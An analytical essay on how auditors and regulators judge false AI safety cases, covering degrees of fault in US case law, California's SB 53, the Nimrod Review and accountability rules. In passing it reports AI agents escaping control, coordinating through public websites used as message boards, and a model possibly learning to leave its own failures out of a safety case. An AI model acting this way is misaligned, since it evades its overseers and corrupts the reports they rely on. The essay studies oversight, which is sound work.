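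Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if accountants' independence rules applied to it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports criticism of METR's reliance on Anthropic's cooperation.

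According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR therefore has no fee to lose if it offends the company, but it could still lose its access, which an organisation that studies frontier models may value more than a fee.

METR's record is some evidence of independence. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But in every review described here, METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. A reviewer anxious to keep its access might criticise the reasoning and accept the conclusion, but so might an independent reviewer if the models really were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. The record therefore can't settle whether METR is independent. A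 better test would be a case in which METR thought a model was too dangerous and Anthropic wanted to release it.

Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out holding shares in the company under review.

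Developers could reduce the dependence without waiting for a law that requires audits. METR has proposed that they let evaluators interview staff privately, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on their access. A contract could also guarantee access for a fixed period. A developer could still shut out a critic early, but the contract would let the evaluator announce it publicly.

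## Honest error, negligence and reckless disregard

METR found that Anthropic had given it a wrong answer about training pressure, and it could record the error without deciding whose fault it was. A regulator setting a penalty, or a board deciding whether to trust the same team's next safety case, also needs to know whether the authors could have caught the error, suspected it, or put it there on purpose.

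### Five degrees of fault

Suppose M's safety case states that M's filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, when the true figure is 80%. That claim is equally false in every row of this table.

| Degree of fault | The author's state of mind | How the 99% got into the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Took reasonable care and had no reason for doubt | The test software had a bug that the usual checks could not reveal |
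| Negligence | Had no doubts, but a careful person would have found the mistake | The author copied the wrong column, and nobody did the second check that company policy requires |
| Reckless disregard | Had serious doubts, or ignored an obvious risk of falsehood | An engineer warned that the test had probably skipped the hardest requests, and the author published without asking more |
| Knowledge | Knew the figure was false | The author had read the 80% result but did not want to redo the document |
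| Intent to deceive | Knew it was false and wanted readers to believe it | The author kept the 99% so that the board would approve the release |

Cruise's admitted intent to obstruct an investigation belongs in the last row. Most disputes are about whether a false statement was negligent or reckless, because many laws punish false statements only if they were at least reckless. The two are also hard to tell apart, since the same careless sentence can be either, depending on what its author was thinking.

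### What counts as reckless

The best-known definition of reckless disregard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's defamation ruling in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, went on television and read out a union member's answers to questions he had asked. One answer falsely accused Thompson, a deputy sheriff, of taking money from the union's president. Thompson sued and won at trial. As a public official, he had to prove that St. Amant knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Louisiana's highest court found recklessness, partly because St. Amant had relied on a single informant without checking with others in the union office.

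The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that recklessness requires evidence that the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth, and that failing to investigate when a prudent person would have is not enough. St. Amant had known his informant for about eight months and had verified other things the man told him, and the informant had sworn to his answers.

The Court acknowledged the objection that this test "puts a premium on ignorance", since a speaker who never asks questions may never have doubts. It replied that a defendant cannot win just by claiming good faith. A jury can infer doubts if the speaker invented the story, relied on an anonymous phone call, or had obvious reasons to distrust the source. The Court also thought a stricter rule would make people afraid to criticise officials. Justice Fortas dissented, arguing that St. Amant had a duty to check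 before he accused someone of a crime.

Fortas's view suits safety cases better. A developer has the records and is describing its own product to people who usually cannot verify its claims, so it has much less excuse than a political candidate for not checking them. "Serious doubts" is still a useful definition of recklessness, but a developer is not careful merely because it had no serious doubts about what it wrote.

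The US False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money, uses a broader term. Under the Act, a person acts "knowingly" in any of three situations:

1. The person actually knows that the information is false.
2. The person deliberately avoids learning whether it is true.
3. The person recklessly disregards whether it is true.

Under the False Claims Act, the government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The Act could apply directly to an AI company that made false safety claims to get paid under a federal contract, but for most safety cases it is only an analogy.

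In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how the False Claims Act's knowledge requirement applies when a rule is ambiguous. Government health programmes paid pharmacies based on their "usual and customary" prices. Two chains allegedly reported their higher list prices even though they sold many drugs at a discount. They argued that a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way, whatever they had thought at the time. The Court unanimously rejected this defence, holding that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant believed when it made the claim. It left the lower courts to decide what the chains had believed.

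Suppose M's safety case says that M passed "all required tests", and the company's policy is unclear about whether a certain test was required. A lawyer later finds a plausible reading of the policy under which it was not. Under *SuperValu*, that reading would not help a company whose staff had believed that the test was required. The Court left open whether a risk can be so obvious that ignoring it is reckless even if the defendant never noticed it. An auditor who finds recklessness because a risk was obvious, without evidence of actual doubt, should therefore say so.

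### Judging the conclusion before the author

A defendant who challenges a search warrant under *Franks* must show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or recklessly and that the statement was material. Police often write affidavits quickly and from tips, so the Court required officers to believe what they swear but did not require every fact to be correct. Voiding a warrant also excludes real evidence of a crime, and it deters little if the officer made an honest mistake.

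The first purpose of a safety audit, which has no such remedy to limit, is to find out whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An innocent error can destroy that support. In the earlier worked example, correcting for the testers giving M too little time raises the probability that M is dangerous from 2.7% to 12.2%, even if they did so by mistake. If the developer instead lied about having a Nobel laureate among its biologists, the probability would stay at 2.7%, but the auditor would have reason to trust the developer's other statements less.

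If an auditor reported a problem only after finding both that the conclusion was wrong and that its author was dishonest, an honest but dangerous mistake would go unreported. It is better to assess the conclusion and record the result before considering the author's honesty. Otherwise sympathy for a sincere author, or anger at a dishonest one, may influence the technical judgement.

### Finding doubt in the records

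People rarely write down their doubts about a figure they are about to publish, so an auditor usually has to infer them. The most direct evidence is a warning that the author received before signing. A specific warning from the person who ran the test counts for more than a general remark that filter results are unreliable. The auditor should also look at the warnings that proved false, because an author who gets 200 warnings a month, nearly all of them false alarms, may ignore a correct one without being reckless.

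Contrary test results in the author's possession are similar evidence, but the author may not have read them. File-access logs may show whether the author opened the results, and a reply in which the author mentions a figure from them is stronger evidence of reading.

A skipped check is more ambiguous. In *Curtis Publishing Co. v. Butts* (1967), a magazine had accused a university athletic director of fixing a football game, on the word of a man who had accidentally overheard a telephone call. According to a summary on Justia, the director argued that the magazine had departed seriously from good investigative standards. It knew its informant was on criminal probation, yet it published without looking at his notes or the film of the game. The Supreme Court upheld the award against the magazine. St. Amant had also skipped checks, but nothing in the record showed that he had reason to distrust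 his source. An auditor should therefore ask whether the author had reason for doubt, how long the check would have taken, and whether the company normally does it.

Drafts can also reveal doubts about a claim. Suppose one version of M's safety case reads "M's filters fail in some languages" and the next reads "M's filters are slightly less consistent in some languages". The auditor looks for new information that arrived between the two versions. A better test result would justify the change. If there was only a complaint from the sales team, the author probably changed the claim to please someone. But an editor may have softened the sentence without ever seeing the evidence, so the auditor needs to know who made each change.

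### One safety case, eleven days of messages

In this invented example, the safety case states that M's filters block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons "in all supported languages". M's head of safety signs it on May 14.

| Date | What the records show |
|---|---|
| May 3 | An engineer sends the head of safety a results file and writes that the filters blocked 99% of requests |
| May 5 | The head of safety adds "in all supported languages" without opening the file, which covers only English |
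| May 7 | A contractor posts, in a channel that the head of safety does not follow, that M answered several dangerous requests in Swahili |
| May 10, morning | The engineer tells the head of safety about the post, warns that the test was probably in English only, and offers to run a one-day test in Swahili |
| May 10, afternoon | The head of safety replies that the engineer is probably right, but that the board meets on May 14 and the sentence should stay |
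| May 12 | The engineer runs the test anyway and finds that the filters blocked 71%. The head of safety opens the result |
| May 13 | The head of safety asks a colleague to keep the result out of the board's papers so that the board will approve the release |

On May 5 the head of safety is negligent for not opening the file, which would have taken a minute. The contractor's post does not change that, since the head of safety has not seen it. The head of safety becomes reckless on the afternoon of May 10, when the reply shows that they share the engineer's doubt and intend to publish anyway. By May 12 the head of safety knows the sentence is false, and the message of May 13 shows an intent to deceive.

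Strictly, the reckless or dishonest statement happens only at the signing. If the head of safety had deleted the sentence on May 13, the earlier messages would still show a bad attitude, but there would be no false safety case.

Without the afternoon reply, the auditor would have only a warning. That might be enough to show recklessness under *St. Amant* if the head of safety had read it, since it was specific, came from the person who ran the test and would have taken one day to check. If the head of safety had instead replied, sincerely but wrongly, that another team had already tested Swahili in April, the sentence would be just as false, but the auditor could no longer call it reckless on this evidence.

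### California's rule on false statements

SB 53 sets a different standard. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they handle those risks. It also prohibits large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their own safety frameworks.

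Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so a sincere but unreasonable statement gets no protection. If M's head of safety had signed on May 6, before any warning, the sentence would not have been reckless under *St. Amant*. The company would still have had trouble calling it reasonable, since nobody had opened the results file. The California rule's ordinary wording therefore covers negligence as well as recklessness, though courts have yet to settle how they will read it. Lawmakers added the exemption while narrowing the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

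The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* now sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers are also prohibited from misleading people about catastrophic risk, but this clause sets no penalty for them. For a company with annual revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. The clause does not specify whether a false sentence repeated in three documents counts as one violation or three.

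A company might respond to the ban by saying less about catastrophic risk. The Court had the same worry about self-censorship in *St. Amant*. SB 53 still requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they could cut back on interviews, blog posts and other voluntary statements. The exemption reduces this danger, provided that courts don't treat every forecast that turns out wrong as unreasonable.

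### Allegations against OpenAI

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the group's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI gave the model that rating, but the group alleged that the company released it without the safeguards.

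OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that this model could not, although it admitted it had no definitive test of that ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

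By analogy with *SuperValu*, the ambiguity would not by itself show that OpenAI acted innocently. The best evidence would be how its staff read the requirement before they rated the model. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the release, which counts against a charge of concealment. But SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exemption covers only statements. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI could be liable for the missing safeguards even if it sincerely believed it had complied.

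By September, The Midas Project had made further accusations against OpenAI. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, counts at least three alleged breaches in 2026. In May, OpenAI published a second framework, under which it would give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that the company published no such levels for GPT-6 Astra or two earlier releases. OpenAI disputes the group's interpretation and had assessed the models under its older framework. Anyone can check the system cards for the levels, but only internal records could show whether OpenAI forgot them, decided that it did not need them, or assigned them and kept them private.

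California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring, and that it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The two verbs describe different degrees of fault, because someone who misses a sign may be negligent, while someone who sees it and ignores it may be reckless. In a newsletter quoted by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged the more serious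 fault, writing that the company "disregarded red flags".

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

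The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had earlier said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. That threshold does not limit SB 53's ban on false statements, but the Unfair Competition Law may be easier to use. California courts applying it generally ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, so the state might win without proving what anyone at OpenAI believed. The penalties the state requests are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

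The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To show that OpenAI's assurances were reckless, the state would have to compare when staff learned of each incident with when they approved each assurance. An incident they already knew about could show that they had reason to doubt the assurance. A later incident could not show this, though it might show that OpenAI should have withdrawn the assurance.

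Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's effects on its users pleads both negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General bases the allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and all others on "information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but has not confirmed first-hand. Outsiders are often in this position because they can read what a company published but need its records to learn what the people who wrote it knew.

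### When no single person knew

Sometimes the records show that a company had all the facts but nobody in it had put them together. For example, one employee may know that M's filters fail in Swahili and another that the safety case covers all languages, but the two have never spoken. US courts have disagreed about whether a company in this position "knew" that its safety case was false.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report such withdrawals but did not. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the other parts, the bank knew them all. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction. This collective-knowledge doctrine prevents a company from escaping liability by dividing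 its work into small enough pieces.

Critics answer that fraud involves a dishonest state of mind, and that a company does not acquire one just because the knowledge of several innocent employees is added together. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court overturned a False Claims Act verdict because the jury could have based it on collective knowledge. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and was accused of hiding conflicts of interest. Even in the bank's case, the appeals court relied partly on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

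A middle position allows a court to infer that someone senior knew a statement was false, even if it can't tell who. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that so important an announcement would have been approved by someone who knew it was false.

The critics are right about lying, but a company can also be careless or reckless in how it collects information. An auditor should first look for one person who knew the fact and knew what the statement said. At Cruise, a lawyer who approved the misleading crash report had that morning called the car's movement the "biggest issue". If there is no such person, the auditor should find out why the information did not reach the people who needed it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders had identified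 the agents' message board, but the company has written that the leaders who handled the next incident were unaware of it. That can happen without anyone lying. It would be reckless only if somebody in charge had known that warnings were getting lost and left the system as it was.

SB 53's exemption reduces this problem, because a company that never asked its own engineers about a safety claim would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable, regardless of what each employee knew.

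### Tests that a developer avoids

A developer can also stay ignorant on purpose. Suppose M's head of safety had told the engineer on May 10 not to test Swahili because a bad result would have to go to the board. There would then be no 71% result for an auditor to find.

US courts call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. A developer that commissioned an outside review of M while hiding the contractor's post about Swahili would be doing something similar.

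Both parts are necessary because every developer leaves many tests undone. Most would cost too much or yield little information, and skipping those is not a fault. A planned test that the developer cancelled after worrying early results would be stronger evidence of avoidance, as would an instruction not to put a concern in writing. The auditor should ask what the skipped test would have cost and compare that with what the developer spends on tests it expects to pass.

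A missing test can be evidence about the model too. Suppose developers skip a certain test 60% of the time when their model has a dangerous capability, because early signs have made them nervous, and 20% of the time when it does not, because of the cost. If the auditor starts with a 20% probability that M has the capability, learning that the developer skipped the test raises it to:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

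The numbers are invented, and the effect disappears if developers have no early signs to react to. But the example shows why an auditor should not treat a skipped test as neutral when the developer may have guessed the result.

Punishing only false claims that developers know are false would give them a reason to avoid tests like this one. The False Claims Act removes some of that incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. An auditor can remove more of it by treating any claim that depends on the missing test as unsupported, whatever the developer's motive. M's developer would then have to test the filters in Swahili or stop claiming that they work in it.

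## Who is accountable for the account

After an auditor has found a false statement and worked out what its authors knew, someone still has to correct it and face the consequences. This is rarely one person, because different people write, approve and publish a safety case, and each can blame the others.

### Four kinds of accountability

Suppose an analyst drafts M's safety case, the head of safety approves it and the developer publishes it. The analyst is accountable for reporting the evidence faithfully, and the head of safety is accountable for the decision to rely on it. If the safety case is false, the company normally bears the legal liability, such as a fine. Somebody also has a duty to explain how the error occurred, whether or not anyone was at fault. A company can pay a fine without fulfilling this duty, and the only person who can explain the error may be an analyst who made an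 honest mistake.

Section 11 of the US Securities Act, the law at issue in *Omnicare*, divides liability for a filing between the company and the people behind it. The company is liable for a material falsehood no matter how careful it was. Directors and the executives who signed can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document. An outside expert, such as an accountant, is liable only for the part they certified.

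Section 11 doesn't apply to safety cases, but a similar division of responsibility would suit them. M's developer would answer for any material error, and the head of safety would have to show what they had checked. A reviewer who endorsed only the chapter on biological weapons would not answer for the rest. Section 11 does not cover junior employees who draft the document without signing it. The same exemption seems fair for M's analyst, who can't delay a release or order another test but should still have to pass on any doubts.

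A regulator that accepts a safety case should be able to explain why the evidence satisfied it. The developer remains accountable after the case is accepted, because the regulator relied on the developer's facts. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident notifications but doesn't approve them, so a developer can't treat the office's silence as agreement.

### The Nimrod safety case

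On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

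UK regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job properly. The Review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

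That impression was a half-truth, and it was material under the correction test because an auditor who added only the missing assessment of H73 could no longer have accepted that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel could reach a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a bay with no fire suppression system.

The later checks failed too. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Its approval was worse than none, because it looked like a second opinion. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have noticed the problem, but they had no part in the safety case and few knew it existed. Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

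In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave describes the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturers. This is simpler than the Review's account, and the difference affects who was responsible, because the ministry's own team rated the fatal hazard as tolerable.

### Whom the Review named

The Review criticised ten people by name. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* gives the reasons:

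| Person | Role | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| General Sir Sam Cowan | Chief of Defence Logistics until 2002 | Set a 20% cost-cutting target without enough thought for safety |
| Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger | Cowan's successor | Did not question whether the target was still realistic |
| Group Captain George Baber | Leader of the ministry's project team | Did not make safety his first priority or take reasonable care in signing off |
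| Wing Commander Michael Eagles | Head of air vehicle | Delegated the whole project to someone too inexperienced |
| Frank Walsh | The ministry team's safety manager | Assessed hazards carelessly and covered over his mistakes |
| Chris Lowe | BAE's chief airworthiness engineer | Managed the work poorly and concealed that it was incomplete |
| Richard Oldfield | BAE's project leader | Did not admit to large gaps in the analysis |
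| Eric Prince | BAE's flight systems and avionics manager | Was prepared to see the customer misled about how complete the work was |
| Martyn Mahy | QinetiQ's task manager | Signed off reports, or approved the signing, without reading them |
| Colin Blagrove | QinetiQ's technical assurance manager | Failed to prevent an inappropriate sign-off |

Cowan and Pledger neither wrote nor approved the safety case, but they set the conditions in which others did. The Review also found that Walsh should never have had to manage the project with so little supervision, but it still called not admitting his mistakes his most serious failing. Walsh's fault didn't reduce that of Eagles, who had given him the job, because one person's accountability doesn't lessen another's.

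BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if true, this would not answer the charge that BAE hid the number of open hazards from its customer. QinetiQ said it would try to learn from the report.

In March 2009, after two families sued, the ministry had accepted legal responsibility for the deaths. The RAF moved two officers to posts with no safety duties, according to The Independent, but nobody faced prosecution. In *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims*, Owen reports that Baber answered "no comment" to every question from RAF investigators. One victim's mother said the investigators had told her that nearly everyone else they approached refused to give a statement, and that BAE employees sent identical letters declining to help.

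The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations (UK MAA, 2014). In 2010 it set up a safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in response to the Review.

### When an AI model writes part of the account

Organisations that outsource work should not outsource their thinking, argues Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The same advice applies to a developer that uses an AI model to draft a safety case or summarise test logs. The argument that people remain responsible for the result has four steps:

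1. Whoever is accountable for a document must be able to explain it, correct it and bear a cost if it is false.
2. A model can write an explanation, but that is one more output to check, and a court can't fine the model. If the developer retrains or withdraws it, that is the developer's decision.
3. People chose to use the model, gave it instructions, decided how much of its work to check, and published the result in the company's name.
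4. Those people and the company therefore remain accountable.

The strongest objection is that responsibility requires knowledge and control. A model might write 500 pages from a million transcripts, far more than any team could read. If an invented result gets past a careful review, nobody intended it or could reasonably have found it. Blaming the person who signed would then be scapegoating. Philosophers call this situation a responsibility gap.

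The objection is right about blame, but the company can still owe a correction and bear the cost, just as a company is liable without fault under Section 11. The person who signs also controls what the document claims. Suppose a model reads 10,000 of M's transcripts and reports that none contains dangerous advice. If 1% of its judgements are wrong, someone who rechecks 100 at random has a 37% chance of finding no mistakes. Rechecking 300 lowers that chance to about 5%.

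After 300 clean checks, the head of safety can write that the model's error rate is probably below 1%, but not that all 10,000 transcripts are free of dangerous advice, because a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 bad transcripts. A head of safety who signs the stronger claim is responsible for claiming more than the checks support. If the company's deadline left no time for any checks, whoever set the deadline shares that responsibility, as Cowan did for his cost target.

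When Deloitte's AI tools invented references, the Australian government held the firm accountable, not the software. A safety case raises a further problem because the model that drafts it may also be its subject, and might leave out its own failures by mistake or because it has learned to. The developer should therefore record which model wrote each passage, which sources it used and who checked the passage, and should take the logs from a system that the model can't alter.

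### Three ways to attach responsibility

| Rule | Who answers | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, personally | Up to 20 years in prison under a related section | In force for listed companies' financial reports |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | The company | 3% of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
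| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The company, voluntarily | None | Internal teams and outside auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They also certify that they have set up controls that bring important information to their attention, evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days, and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses.

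The part about controls would be the most useful for safety cases. An executive who knows nothing can honestly sign a statement limited to their own knowledge, but would find it harder to certify that bad news reaches senior staff when a contractor's warning about Swahili has stayed in a channel that none of them reads. A certificate for M's safety case could also list what the executive had read. The Nimrod safety case had signatures, but QinetiQ would have found it hard to sign if the form had asked which reports its staff had read.

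Personal certification has a drawback, because executives may ask every manager below them to sign a similar form. This can lead to a real search for problems or just to more paperwork. SB 53 doesn't require an executive to certify a safety case. But if a listed AI company repeats a safety claim in its annual report, the section 302 certificate covers that report.

### What the EU can penalise

In the EU, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and answer questions. Each request must warn that developers can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Act allows fines for negligent answers as well as deliberate ones. For a company with €10 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared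 with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The word "incomplete" lets the Commission penalise a pure omission once it has asked a question. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes an outside investigation that attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The Commission can compare OpenAI's report with those figures and ask about any difference.

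The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and which took place in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The threat of a fine for incomplete answers may persuade a company to start collecting this information, but a fine can't produce information that the company never collected.

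The Commission had sent only information requests by early December. It planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

The company pays these fines, and no named person has to vouch for its answers. The EU has a stricter rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The provider must issue a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility", signed by someone who gives their name and job. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the technical file must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An auditor would know from those signatures whom to interview. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December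 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### The White House Accord's auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. They will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

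Under the Accord, the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work. An audit of those systems could miss a false claim in the safety case. The Accord also sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can define the auditor's job differently. The Nimrod Review criticised QinetiQ for never clarifying its role. A company could avoid that mistake by having its auditor trace a sample of published safety claims back to the original records.

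The board committee may help more. It is supposed to receive reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor, so an executive who kept a bad result out of the board's papers could not be sure the board would never see it.

### Employees who dispute an account

Employees often know of a false statement before any auditor does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a suspected breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so it protects these employees when they report that a safety case contains one. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

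SB 53's protection leaves out contractors, such as the one who found M's failures in Swahili, and doesn't cover telling a journalist. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. It would be less help to someone who thinks a safety case is badly argued but legal.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, made that kind of complaint. He had overseen the writing of safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework. In his resignation essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson writes that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of his critique "substantial and correct".

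The quoted passages criticise OpenAI's safety culture but do not identify a false sentence in any report, so they are not evidence that the reports were inaccurate. They are still a good reason to interview Robinson. An auditor could ask which warnings his team wanted to include, who removed them and where the drafts are. As the lead writer, he shares responsibility for the reports and still has a duty to explain them after leaving the company.

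Developers could reveal such disputes earlier by letting employees attach a signed dissent to a safety case. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with its decisions. A dissent might be wrong, but the board would know about it before relying on the safety case.

### Punishment and candour

The Nimrod case shows how the threat of punishment can silence witnesses. Pledger admitted to the Review that he had not felt fully qualified for his job, but the RAF's later criminal investigation met with near-total silence and produced almost no new information. The comparison is imperfect, because the Review had already criticised some of the witnesses in public and they had little to gain by talking again.

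Aviation separates the people who collect reports from those who punish. US pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can still record a violation it discovers in some other way, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the violation within ten days and meets certain other conditions, including that the violation was unintentional. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

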